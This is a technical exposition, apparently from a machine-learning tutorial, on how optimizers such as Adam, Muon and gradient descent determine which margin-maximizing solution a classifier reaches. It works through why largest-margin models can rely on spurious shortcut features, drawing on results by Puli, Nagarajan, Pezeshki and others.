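- The average of the squared gradients reaches at least as far back as the average of the gradients (β₁ ≤ β₂ in the usual notation), as it does in the usual settings.
- The learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough that its sum is infinite. Any rate proportional to 1/tᵃ qualifies if a is above 0 and at most 1.

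Later results show what happens when some of these conditions fail.

**The stabilizing constant.** Wang and colleagues proved that Adam tends to the Euclidean solution instead when the stabilizing constant ε is positive and training uses full batches and a constant learning rate. The gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and acts like gradient descent with momentum. This can take a very long time. PyTorch's default is ε = 10⁻⁸, and in the two-feature example the gradients fall to that level only when the training score reaches about 19. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Adam first moved towards the max-norm solution and turned towards the Euclidean one much later. They call the required training time unrealistically long, so the max norm is probably the better guide for most runs.

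**The batch size.** *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with ε = 0, processing one example per step in a fixed cycle. Adam then averages the squares of individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of their average. The paper constructs datasets in which all the features of any one example have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). On these data, Adam uses the same divisor for every weight, so it no longer adjusts weights individually and reaches the Euclidean solution. The proof requires β₁ ≤ β₂, a loss that falls to zero, and a learning rate proportional to 1/tᵃ with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

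For general data, Baek and colleagues analysed an approximation that holds when β₂ is close to 1. If its weights and updates settle into fixed directions, it maximizes a margin under a norm that depends on the data, so the result can be the Euclidean solution, the max-norm solution or neither. In the two-feature example, batching has no effect because every folded training example is the same, so single-example Adam still heads for (0.25, 0.25). Signum (sign descent with momentum) is more predictable because it maximizes the max-norm margin at any batch size if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

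**The learning-rate schedule.** Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, considered learning rates proportional to tᵅ, again with ε = 0 and full batches, in an idealized version of Adam that moves continuously instead of in steps. Their results assume that the loss falls to zero and that the margin, relative to the size of the weights, stays above some positive number. For a linear model there are three cases:

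- If the learning rate falls over time (α between −1 and 0), Adam maximizes the max-norm margin.
- If it is constant or grows no faster than √t (α from 0 to 1/2), Adam still does so provided that the direction of the gradient settles and has no zero entries. Whether the result holds without this condition is an open question.
- If it grows faster than √t, no single norm describes the outcome. Early gradients fix the relative sizes of the divisors, much as in AdaGrad, so the solution depends on the starting weights.

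The two-feature example meets the condition for a constant rate, because its gradient always points along (3, 1). Few people let a learning rate grow faster than √t for long, so for linear models the schedule matters less than the batch size. But the thresholds fall as networks get deeper, and in networks of more than two layers even a constant rate falls under the third case.

When it is unclear which norm applies to an Adam run, the analyst can solve the problem under both. In the original two-feature example, both norms predict that the model will follow the shortcut, so the uncertainty does not matter. With five stable features, the norms predict opposite outcomes, and only testing the trained model on conflict examples can show which prediction is right.

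### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that has attracted attention for training large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Its idealized version corresponds to the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If a model has only one list of weights, as in the two-feature example, the spectral norm equals Euclidean length and gives the same solution. The solutions differ if the features 3 and 1 are instead the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros elsewhere, and the model has a matching matrix of weights. The Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the entries together, still gives diagonal weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while the spectral norm gives 0.25 and 0.25.

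Idealized Muon splits the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, and sets every strength to 1, so the strengths of 3 and 1 in this example both become 1. Without momentum, idealized Muon is spectral descent. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent maximizes the spectral-norm margin when the learning rate decreases as in their sign descent result.

The exact split is expensive to compute, so Muon approximates it. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial

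p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to each strength five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with any fixed number of rounds and any fixed positive ε, Muon tends to the Frobenius solution, the same one as gradient descent. When the gradient is tiny, adding ε to its norm makes the divisor almost constant. The five rounds then multiply every strength by about 3.4445⁵, or 485, so the update is simply a multiple of the gradient.

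The result applies to two-class problems with separable data and full batches, and the constant step size η must be small. Let R be the Frobenius norm of the largest example, u the largest factor by which the rounds can multiply a strength, and γ a margin that some weights of Frobenius norm 1 achieve. Without momentum, the conditions are

- logistic loss: η ≤ 4ε/(R²u)
- exponential loss: ηR²u·e^(ηRu) ≤ γ.

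A version with momentum holds for logistic loss under a different limit on the step size. With the default settings and logistic loss, the example requires a step size of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, far too small for practical training. But the same drift can occur with much larger steps. Wu and colleagues trained on a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, using exponential loss and a step size of 0.05, well above its limit. Over 500,000 updates, the ratio of the two weights approached 2, the Frobenius value, and did so earlier when ε was larger.

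As with Adam, a real run may stop long before this limit matters. The update becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient is well below ε/485, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before that, the direction depends largely on the polynomial, which only roughly approximates the exact split. Applying it five times to the example's strengths gives about 0.75 for the shortcut and 1.13 for the stable feature, so the smaller feature gets the larger weight. The shortcut would still supply two-thirds of the score, and the conflict score would be −0.33, which is still wrong. Wu and colleagues proved that with ε = 0, a single training example and weights that start at zero, the weights keep the direction of this first update throughout training. Removing ε therefore does not by itself restore the spectral solution.

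They found that Muon does maximize the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the step count. This result assumes exponential loss, no momentum, a step size proportional to 1/t and a simpler cubic polynomial. By their formula, that means 63 rounds by step 300,000, compared with the usual five. For the usual polynomial, they proved margin maximization only for an ε that changes at random in proportion to the gradient, and it is not known whether a fixed positive ε could work.

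### Predictions by optimizer

All the rows assume separable data. The shares and conflict scores are for the two-feature example, in its matrix form for Muon.

| Optimizer | Norm | Main conditions | Shortcut's share | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Euclidean | Exponential-tailed loss, small constant step | 0.90 | −0.8 |
| Sign descent | Max | Decaying learning rate | 0.75 | −0.5 |
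| Coordinate descent | Sum | Exponential loss, small bounded steps | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| Adam, ε = 0, full batches | Max | β₁ ≤ β₂, decaying rate; a constant rate needs a settled gradient direction with no zero entries | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Adam, ε = 0, one example per step | Depends on the data | β₁ ≤ β₂, decaying rate | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Adam, ε > 0, full batches | Euclidean, often after a long max-norm phase | Constant rate, gradients far below ε | 0.90 | −0.8 |
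| Spectral descent (idealized Muon without momentum) | Spectral | Exact split, decaying rate | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Muon, fixed number of rounds, ε > 0 | Frobenius | Full batches, very small constant step | 0.90 | −0.8 |

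## Carrying the margin calculation over to deep networks

In a linear model, the data and the optimizer's norm usually determine a single solution. Training also increases the margin in a deep network, but the theorems only narrow the candidates to weights that meet certain conditions. Several sets of weights can meet these conditions and still make opposite predictions on a conflict example.

### Homogeneous networks and the normalized margin

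The theorems cover homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A linear model has order 1. A network with L layers has order L if it has no biases (constants that a unit adds to its input) and its units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight.

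As in a linear model, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted labels, so the normalized margin divides the lowest training score by the length of the weights raised to the power L:

min y·f(x) / ‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss must have an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does. The proof for ReLU networks assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof for steps of ordinary size requires a small learning rate and a network whose output varies smoothly with its weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

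The smoothed margin replaces the lowest score with log(1/S), where S is the sum of e^(−y·f(x)) over the training examples. If two examples both score 3, log(1/S) is 2.3. If both score 30, it is 29.3, so the smoothing matters less as scores grow.

Let h be the direction in which S falls fastest. Lyu and Li's key inequality amounts to saying that the logarithm of the smoothed margin grows at a rate of at least

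(L / θ·h) × (‖h‖² − (θ·h)² / ‖θ‖²).

Homogeneity makes θ·h positive when the network classifies every example correctly. The second bracket is the squared length of the component of h perpendicular to the weights, so it cannot be negative. The smoothed margin therefore rises whenever the gradient changes the direction of the weights, and it can level off only as the gradient aligns with the weights.

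### What the limit has to satisfy

When the gradient lines up with the weights, the rescaled weights satisfy the same Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions as in the linear shortest-weights problem, with the gradient of each training score in place of the example. These first-order conditions mean that no small change can shorten the weights at a steady rate while keeping every score at 1 or more. Weights that satisfy them are called a KKT point.

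In a deep network, a point that meets these conditions is no longer guaranteed to be the solution. It could be a local minimum, a saddle point or a local maximum.

Lyu and Li proved that if the direction of the weights converges, it converges to a KKT point. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers. They proved that under gradient flow the direction traces a path of finite length, so it converges, and so does the normalized score of every training example.

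The two-feature example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose each feature passes through its own pair of weights, so that the score is u₁v₁ times the shortcut plus u₂v₂ times the stable feature. This two-layer diagonal network can compute exactly the same functions as the linear model. With the single folded example (3, 1), the KKT conditions are

u₁ = 3λv₁, v₁ = 3λu₁, u₂ = λv₂, v₂ = λu₂,

where λ is the coefficient of that example. The first pair of equations implies that either the shortcut weights are zero or λ = 1/3. The second pair implies that either the stable weights are zero or λ = 1. Since λ cannot be both, only one feature can survive. One KKT solution uses only the shortcut and the other uses only the stable feature, and they disagree on the conflict example.

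The shortcut-only weights have a squared length of 2/3, compared with 2 for the stable-only weights, so the shortcut has the larger margin. The stable-only solution is not a local optimum, because moving a little weight to the shortcut lets the stable weights shrink by more. Gradient flow approaches it only from special starting points, such as shortcut weights of exactly zero.

From nearby starting points, the network does eventually follow the shortcut, but training may never get that far. If the shortcut weights start at 0.001 and the stable weights at 1, the network gets the conflict example right until its training score reaches about 1,155. By then the loss is about e^(−1,155), which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

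### When the limit is an optimum

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, determined when gradient flow is guaranteed to reach an optimum of the margin problem. One of their counterexamples has two hidden ReLUs and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. The first unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit never receives a gradient, so the first has to fit both examples alone.

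When the resulting weights are scaled to give both examples a score of 1, their squared length is 8. It would be about 3.9 if each unit handled one input. With randomly oriented starting weights, this failure occurs about 0.6% of the time. Moving the inputs closer to opposite directions can make the gap arbitrarily large, but also makes this starting arrangement rarer.

| Network | What gradient flow is guaranteed to reach |
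|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | A global optimum |
| Diagonal linear, two layers | Possibly not a local optimum; a global one if no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit |
| Diagonal linear, three or more layers | Possibly not a local optimum, even if no weights vanish |
| Fully connected ReLU, two layers | Possibly not a local optimum; a local one if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every training example |
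| Convolutional, two layers | Possibly not a local optimum, even if every hidden unit has a non-zero input |

Apart from the ReLU example, most of these failures rely on a specially chosen starting point, and Vardi and colleagues did not calculate how often random starts would produce them. The KKT conditions can still rule out candidates, such as every mixture of the two features in the diagonal network.

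### Small weights can mean different functions

The linear model and the diagonal network can compute the same functions, but with gradient descent the shortcut contributes 90% of the score in the linear model, while its share normally tends towards 100% in the diagonal network. The results differ because the margin problem measures the size of the weights, and the size needed to compute a given function depends on how the network builds that function from its weights.

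In the diagonal network, a feature's two weights produce an overall weight β with the smallest squared length when both equal √|β| in absolute value. That squared length is 2|β|, so minimizing the length of the full weight vector means minimizing the sum of |β| over features, even though the optimizer is ordinary gradient descent. With L layers, the minimum squared length for each feature becomes L·|β|^(2/L). As L grows, this quantity depends less on how large each overall weight is and more on how many features the network uses.

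Vardi and colleagues describe earlier results for other linear networks. In a fully connected network, the shortest weight vector gives the function with the smallest Euclidean norm, so depth doesn't change the prediction. In a convolutional network whose filters are as wide as the input, the rule for diagonal networks applies to the function's Fourier coefficients, which are its strengths at different frequencies. Such a network tends to learn functions made of a few waves that extend across the whole input, which isn't obvious from the requirement to keep the weights small.

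The choice of architecture can therefore reverse the prediction on the conflict example. With one shortcut feature of size 3 and ten stable features of size 1, the largest-margin fully connected linear network gets 9/19 of its score from the shortcut and 10/19 from the stable features, so it narrowly classifies the conflict example correctly. The largest-margin diagonal network uses only the shortcut and misclassifies the example.

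### Other optimizers

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2025) extended the margin result to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. After the network fits the data, the smoothed margin in the optimizer's own norm never decreases. The paper's proof that the limit is a KKT point did not cover the max norm or the sum norm, but Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues covered every norm in a later revision of the paper's 2024 preprint.

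Adam and Muon are harder because they use running averages of past gradients. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam tends to a KKT point for the max norm. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm among the layers' weight matrices. Their theorems assume the following:

- The network is homogeneous and smooth. Squared ReLUs qualify but ordinary ReLUs do not.
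- Training uses full batches and infinitely small steps. Adam has no stabilizing constant, and Muon splits the gradient exactly.
- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum is infinite. For four layers, that means faster than t^(−3/4).
- The direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. For gradient flow this is a theorem, but here it is an assumption.
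- For Adam, β₁ ≤ β₂, the learning rate never rises, and no entry of the gradient is zero at the start.

People who train with Muon often use Adam for the parameters that are not matrices. Gronich and Vardi showed that the norm is then the larger of two quantities: the max norm of the Adam parameters, and the spectral norm of the matrices multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing this ratio can therefore change which solution has the largest margin.

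Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. This also held for ordinary ReLUs, although the theorems cover these only under a further condition, which the runs seemed to violate. These runs set Adam's stabilizing constant to only 10⁻²⁰. With the usual 10⁻⁸, Adam eventually shifted towards the Euclidean margin, as it does in linear models, but only after the loss fell below 10⁻⁷.

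A larger margin did not necessarily improve performance on new data. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small, sparse network and trained wider ones to reproduce them. Coordinate descent, which favours sparse weights, often generalized well. But when they trained with gradient descent until the network fitted the data and only then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy barely improved. Much of what determined test accuracy had therefore happened before the network fitted the data, whereas the theorems describe training after that point.

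### Predicting the algorithm for modular addition

The margin calculation has had its clearest success with modular addition, where sums wrap around at a number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 5, 3 + 4 = 2. Nanda and colleagues had found that small transformers trained on this task represented numbers as rotations. For p = 5, each step is a turn of 72°, so 3 and 4 become 216° and 288°. These add up to 504°, one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2.

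Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why a network would learn this and not, say, a lookup table. They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score for answer c when the inputs are a and b. Here u, v and w are lists of p weights. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. The network has order 3, and the norm takes the Euclidean length of each hidden unit's weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

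A lookup table fits the data perfectly. It needs two hidden units for each pair of inputs, or 50 for p = 5. Each pair of units raises the score of the right answer for one pair of inputs and affects nothing else. The proof that such a network does not have the largest margin starts by replacing the worst case with an average.

The smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap over all inputs and wrong answers. The average is a sum of separate contributions from the hidden units, so one can find the best kind of unit by considering a single unit on its own.

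**Finding the best unit.** Expanding the square gives u²w + v²w + 2uvw. The first two terms average out, which leaves the product of all three lists. A Fourier transform writes each list as a sum of waves, and only waves with the same frequency in u, v and w contribute. Each frequency adds the product of its three amplitudes, while the norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes.

Putting all the amplitude into one frequency is best. If the squared amplitudes can add up to 3, a single frequency can have three amplitudes of 1, whose product is 1. Splitting the same total equally between two frequencies makes every amplitude 0.71, and the two products add up to only 0.71. The best unit is therefore a cosine wave of the same frequency in all three lists, with the phases of u and v adding up to the phase of w.

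**Combining the units.** Two such units can produce a product of cosines, because

(cos a + cos b)² cos c − (cos a − cos b)² cos c = 4 cos a cos b cos c.

Eight units per frequency are enough to compute cos(a + b − c), where a, b and c are converted to angles at that frequency. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. For p = 5 there are two frequencies, and their scores depend only on how far c is from the right answer.

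| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The gap is 2.5 for every input and every wrong answer, so the smallest gap equals the average and no network can do better. Using only frequency 1 at twice the strength would have the same norm but a smallest gap of only 1.38. Morwani and colleagues proved that with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every largest-margin network consists of single-frequency units and uses every frequency. Its margin is

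√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

For p = 5, the Fourier network's margin is 0.030, about twice the lookup table's 0.015 when the table's weights are scaled to maximize its margin. For p = 71, the Fourier network's margin is about six times the lookup table's.

The team then trained a network with 500 hidden units on the whole addition table for p = 71, with a small penalty on the same norm. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost every unit had a single frequency. With ordinary ReLUs and a Euclidean penalty, neither of which the theorem covers, most units still had about 90% of their power in one frequency. The same method correctly predicted what networks learn on parity, where the answer depends on whether the product of certain input bits is +1 or −1. The largest-margin network gives the irrelevant bits zero weight and the relevant bits weights of equal size.

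The modular addition result predicts which mechanism the network learns. The training set contains every possible sum, so there are no new inputs on which the lookup table and the Fourier network could give different answers. If some sums were missing, the lookup table would have no answer for them while the Fourier network would still get them right, but the proof doesn't cover that case because it relies on the symmetry of the full addition table. The proof also doesn't show that gradient descent will find the largest margin. It relies on an earlier theorem about the lowest possible loss with a very small penalty on the weights, and the evidence that training gets close comes from experiments.

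### What real networks break

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. A bias in the first layer preserves homogeneity because it acts as a weight on a constant feature. But in a two-layer network with an output bias, doubling every weight and bias multiplies the output bias by two and the rest of the score by four, so the direction of the parameters alone no longer determines the predictions.

A residual connection causes similar trouble because it adds a layer's input directly to its output. When the layer's weights double, its output grows but the added input stays the same. Normalization layers cause a different problem. They rescale the network's internal values to a standard size, so shrinking the weights just before one leaves the scores almost unchanged. The normalized margin can therefore grow without any prediction changing.

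Experiments suggest that some of the theory's conclusions still hold after these changes. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks with and without biases on handwritten digits, and the normalized margin kept rising in both. Ji and Telgarsky found that the normalized scores of training images also settled in DenseNet, an image classifier with biases and skip connections. But a rising or settled margin doesn't show that the network is near a KKT point, let alone which one. According to Gronich and Vardi, theorems exist for gradient descent on certain non-homogeneous networks, but extending them to other optimizers is an open problem.

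A more basic assumption, that the model can fit its training data perfectly, fails for ordinary text. Suppose the same opening words appear ten times in the training data, followed by one word seven times and by another three times. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which requires a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A larger difference would raise the loss, so training does not push the weights to grow without limit, and there is no positive margin to maximize.

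Weight decay also stops the weights from growing indefinitely, even on data that a network can fit. For AdamW, Gronich and Vardi point to a result by Xie and Li that does not involve margins. If the model and loss are smooth and training converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping every weight below a fixed size. This result does not require the network to fit the data perfectly, so it is closer to how people train language models. But the KKT conditions are still only first-order, and more than one solution can satisfy them.

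## When the largest-margin solution relies on a shortcut

In the two-feature example, the shortcut agreed with the label in every training example. Real training sets usually contain some counterexamples, such as a few waterbirds photographed on land. A model with enough features can still rely on the shortcut by memorizing these counterexamples, and sometimes this gives a larger margin than using a stable feature that fits every example.

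### One memorized counterexample

If we add one positive example with its shortcut reversed, (−3, 1), to the original training set, the weights of a model with only two features must satisfy both 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weights that do so are (0, 1), so a single counterexample is enough to make the model ignore the shortcut.

We now add a third feature, which is 3 for the counterexample and 0 for every other example. It represents an accidental detail, such as a scratch on one photograph. The second constraint becomes −3w₁ + w₂ + 3w₃ ≥ 1, and the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm are (0.214, 0.357, 0.429).

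On ordinary examples, the shortcut supplies 0.643 of the score and the stable feature supplies 0.357. On the counterexample, these two add up to −0.286, which is on the wrong side, and the noise feature (the scratch) adds 1.286 to bring the score to 1. A new counterexample does not have the scratch, so its score stays at −0.286.

| Solution | Weights (shortcut, stable, noise) | Squared length | Score on training examples | Score on a new counterexample |
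|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut and noise only | (0.333, 0, 0.667) | 0.556 | 1 | −1 |
| Largest margin | (0.214, 0.357, 0.429) | 0.357 | 1 | −0.286 |

Adding counterexamples changes this result, because each one needs its own noise weight, while the stable feature works for all of them. With two counterexamples, each with a private noise feature of size 3, a new counterexample scores exactly 0. With three, it scores 0.18 and the model classifies it correctly. Extra copies of the ordinary examples would not change the result, because they only repeat a constraint.

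Larger noise features let the model memorize examples with smaller weights. If the noise features have size s, the largest-margin model gets new counterexamples wrong whenever the training set contains fewer than 2s²/9 counterexamples. For s = 10, it fails on new counterexamples even when the training set contains 22 of them.

### A theorem for perfect stable features

Puli and colleagues proved that random noise spread over many features can have the same effect. Each input in their model is

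x = (Bz, y, δ),

where y, +1 or −1 with equal probability, is both the label and the stable feature. The shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and B sets its size. The noise δ consists of d − 2 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose n training examples include k counterexamples. The theorem states that in the max-margin solution the shortcut contributes more to the score than the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

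- n is large enough and k is below n/10
- there is enough noise to memorize with: d ≥ C₁k log(3n)
- the shortcut is large enough: B > C₂√(d/k).

C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. The proof builds an alternative to the stable-only model. Its noise weights are proportional to the sum of the counterexamples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label. The dot product of a random noise vector with itself is about d, but with an unrelated one it is typically only about √d. When d is much larger than k, these weights therefore greatly raise the score of every counterexample and barely change the other scores. Because B is large, a small weight on the shortcut is enough to fit the ordinary examples. The alternative's squared length is roughly 4k/d + 1/B², which can be far below the stable-only model's squared length of 1.

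The model therefore does worse than chance on new counterexamples. Their noise is unrelated to the memorized noise, so it is as likely to help as to hurt, and the other two features add up to a negative score. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than training examples if counterexamples are rare enough, so shortcut learning in these models does not require more weights than examples, contrary to what many earlier explanations assumed.

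### The experiment and its limits

In the main experiment, Puli and colleagues set d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9, and trained a linear model with cross-entropy loss on 1,000 examples. In the test set, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model got every training example right and its loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It classified about 90% of the ordinary test examples correctly and about 30% of the counterexamples. A model that relied more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50% on both.

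A network with 200 hidden units also scored below 40% after 40,000 passes through 3,000 examples with d = 100. Weight decay helped little. For a linear model with d = 800, the best setting raised test accuracy to about 50%. Stronger weight decay lowered it again, probably because tightly limiting the weights favours the larger feature.

But the main experiment does not fit the theorem well. With about 100 counterexamples and 300 dimensions, 4k/d is about 1.3, so the competing solution in the proof has a larger norm than the stable-only model. The proof gives no reason to expect the largest-margin solution to rely on the shortcut here, and the model may have been far from its limit when training stopped.

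Training started in a direction that favoured the shortcut. When the weights start at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to the average of y·x, which is 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the stable feature. When these weights are multiplied by the features' sizes, the shortcut contributes 80 times as much as the stable feature to an ordinary example's score. The speed of early learning may explain as much of this result as the margin does.

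### Making the margins equal

A model that uses only a perfect stable feature gives every training example the same score. Puli and colleagues proved a converse for their data when there are more examples than dimensions. If a linear model gives every training example the same positive score b, then with probability 1 its weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0), so it uses only the stable feature.

The memorized counterexample shows why the number of examples matters. In that case, the largest-margin solution relies on the shortcut but still gives both kinds of training example a score of 1. Suppose the training set also includes an ordinary example that happens to have the scratch, (3, 1, 3). The largest-margin weights give it a score of 2.286, and the solution stays the same because the margin problem only requires a score of at least 1. But the only weights that give all three examples an equal score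 b are (0, b, 0).

Puli and colleagues used this idea to design what they call margin-control losses. Unlike cross-entropy, a margin-control loss stops falling at a certain score and then rises again. The simplest of their four losses adds a penalty on the squared score:

log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + λf(x)².

With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a correct score of about 1.18. In the three-example version above, only the stable feature can give every example that score, so the trained model would also give a new counterexample about the same score. The other losses penalize the logarithm of one plus the squared score, reverse the slope of the loss beyond a threshold, or damp large scores before computing the loss. On the synthetic data, margin control brought test accuracy to 100% within 5,000 passes.

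Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on three standard tasks. In Waterbirds, the model classifies the type of bird, and the background is the shortcut. In CelebA, it predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the mention of certain demographic groups is the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, where each group is a combination of label and shortcut. Just Train Twice, a rival method, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

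| Task | Group labels for tuning | Cross-entropy | Just Train Twice | Four margin-control losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 65.6–67.8% |

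Margin control's advantage was clearest when the validation data had no labels for the shortcut, which is usual in practice. But each figure averages only two seeds, and the CelebA baseline of 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

Ordinary cross-entropy can come close to these results with the right settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model was trained with large values of both. Its training was stopped after 13 passes over the training data, when the loss was still about 0.4 on both ordinary examples and counterexamples. Puli and colleagues think the instability of such training keeps the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts.

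### When memorizing is cheaper than learning the rule

An earlier margin argument, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), emphasizes how hard the stable features are to fit. If the data consist of only four distinct points, with a stable feature of ±1 and a shortcut of ±B in every combination, the max-margin solution does not use the shortcut, however rare the counterexamples are. The paper tries to explain why classifiers trained on real images still rely on shortcuts, even when an object's shape determines its label.

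They answered that larger datasets are harder to fit with real stable features. They represented handwritten digits by many random features and found that the shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 got longer each time they added digits. A shorter weight vector is therefore enough if the shortcut is used for the majority and the remaining features fit only the few counterexamples. They call this difference in length a geometric skew.

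Let r be the length needed to fit only the counterexamples without the shortcut, divided by the length needed to fit all the data without it. For a shortcut of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that its weight w in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 negative. If r is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25. In the memorized-counterexample problem, the two lengths are 0.32 and 1, because the noise feature makes the counterexample easy to fit on its own.

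Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight need not cause errors, and they give a case where a model with such a weight still gets every test example right. An analyst should therefore calculate both the shortcut's weight and the model's score on a conflict example.

The trade-off between memorizing exceptions and learning a rule also appears in work on compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the description of the rule and the description of the labels once the rule is known. A complex rule has a description of fixed length, while a simple shortcut leaves exceptions that take longer to describe as the dataset grows. The theory therefore predicts a switch from shortcuts to complex features once there are enough data, and neural networks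 followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. The margin calculation has a similar threshold, reached at two counterexamples when the noise features have size 3, but it compares solutions by the norm of their weights instead of by description length.

### Features that training learns first

Other explanations focus on early training. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, argue that learning one feature quickly can prevent a network from learning others. Once the shortcut gives an example a high score, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network gets little signal to learn the stable feature. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. This happens in the original two-feature example, where the stable feature would supply half of the score with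 a shortcut of size 1 but supplies a tenth with a shortcut of size 3.

Their theorem covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, in a case where two features of different strengths overlap slightly across examples. Puli and colleagues point out that their own data violate the assumption that any two training examples are nearly perpendicular. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the idea to a nonlinear task, XOR, in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree. It proves that a shortcut competes with the true rule and always eventually dominates when the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

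Pezeshki and colleagues proposed the penalty on squared scores before Puli's team did. They called it spectral decoupling because, in their analysis, it lets each feature develop independently. They tested it on coloured digits, with the colours mostly reversed in the test set. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy, compared with 68.4% for spectral decoupling and 73.0% for a model trained on grey images. They tuned every method on the test data, so the figures are optimistic.

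Spectral decoupling weakened the shortcut in this experiment but did not remove it. When the images contained only colour, the models with and without the penalty both followed the colour and scored 9.4%, but the model with the penalty was less confident. The digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour on complete images. On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%, although the better-tuned baseline of Puli and colleagues suggests that much of this gain was possible without the penalty.

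How quickly a network learns a feature depends on the feature's size and its correlation with the label. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that in a two-layer network, a shortcut's early contribution grows in proportion to its correlation with the label times its squared size. Somewhat later in training, the network relies almost entirely on the shortcut for most examples if the shortcut is much less noisy, relative to its size, than the stable feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition for which feature is learned first. Yang's results are for squared loss, so the shortcut's early advantage does not depend on training toward a large margin.

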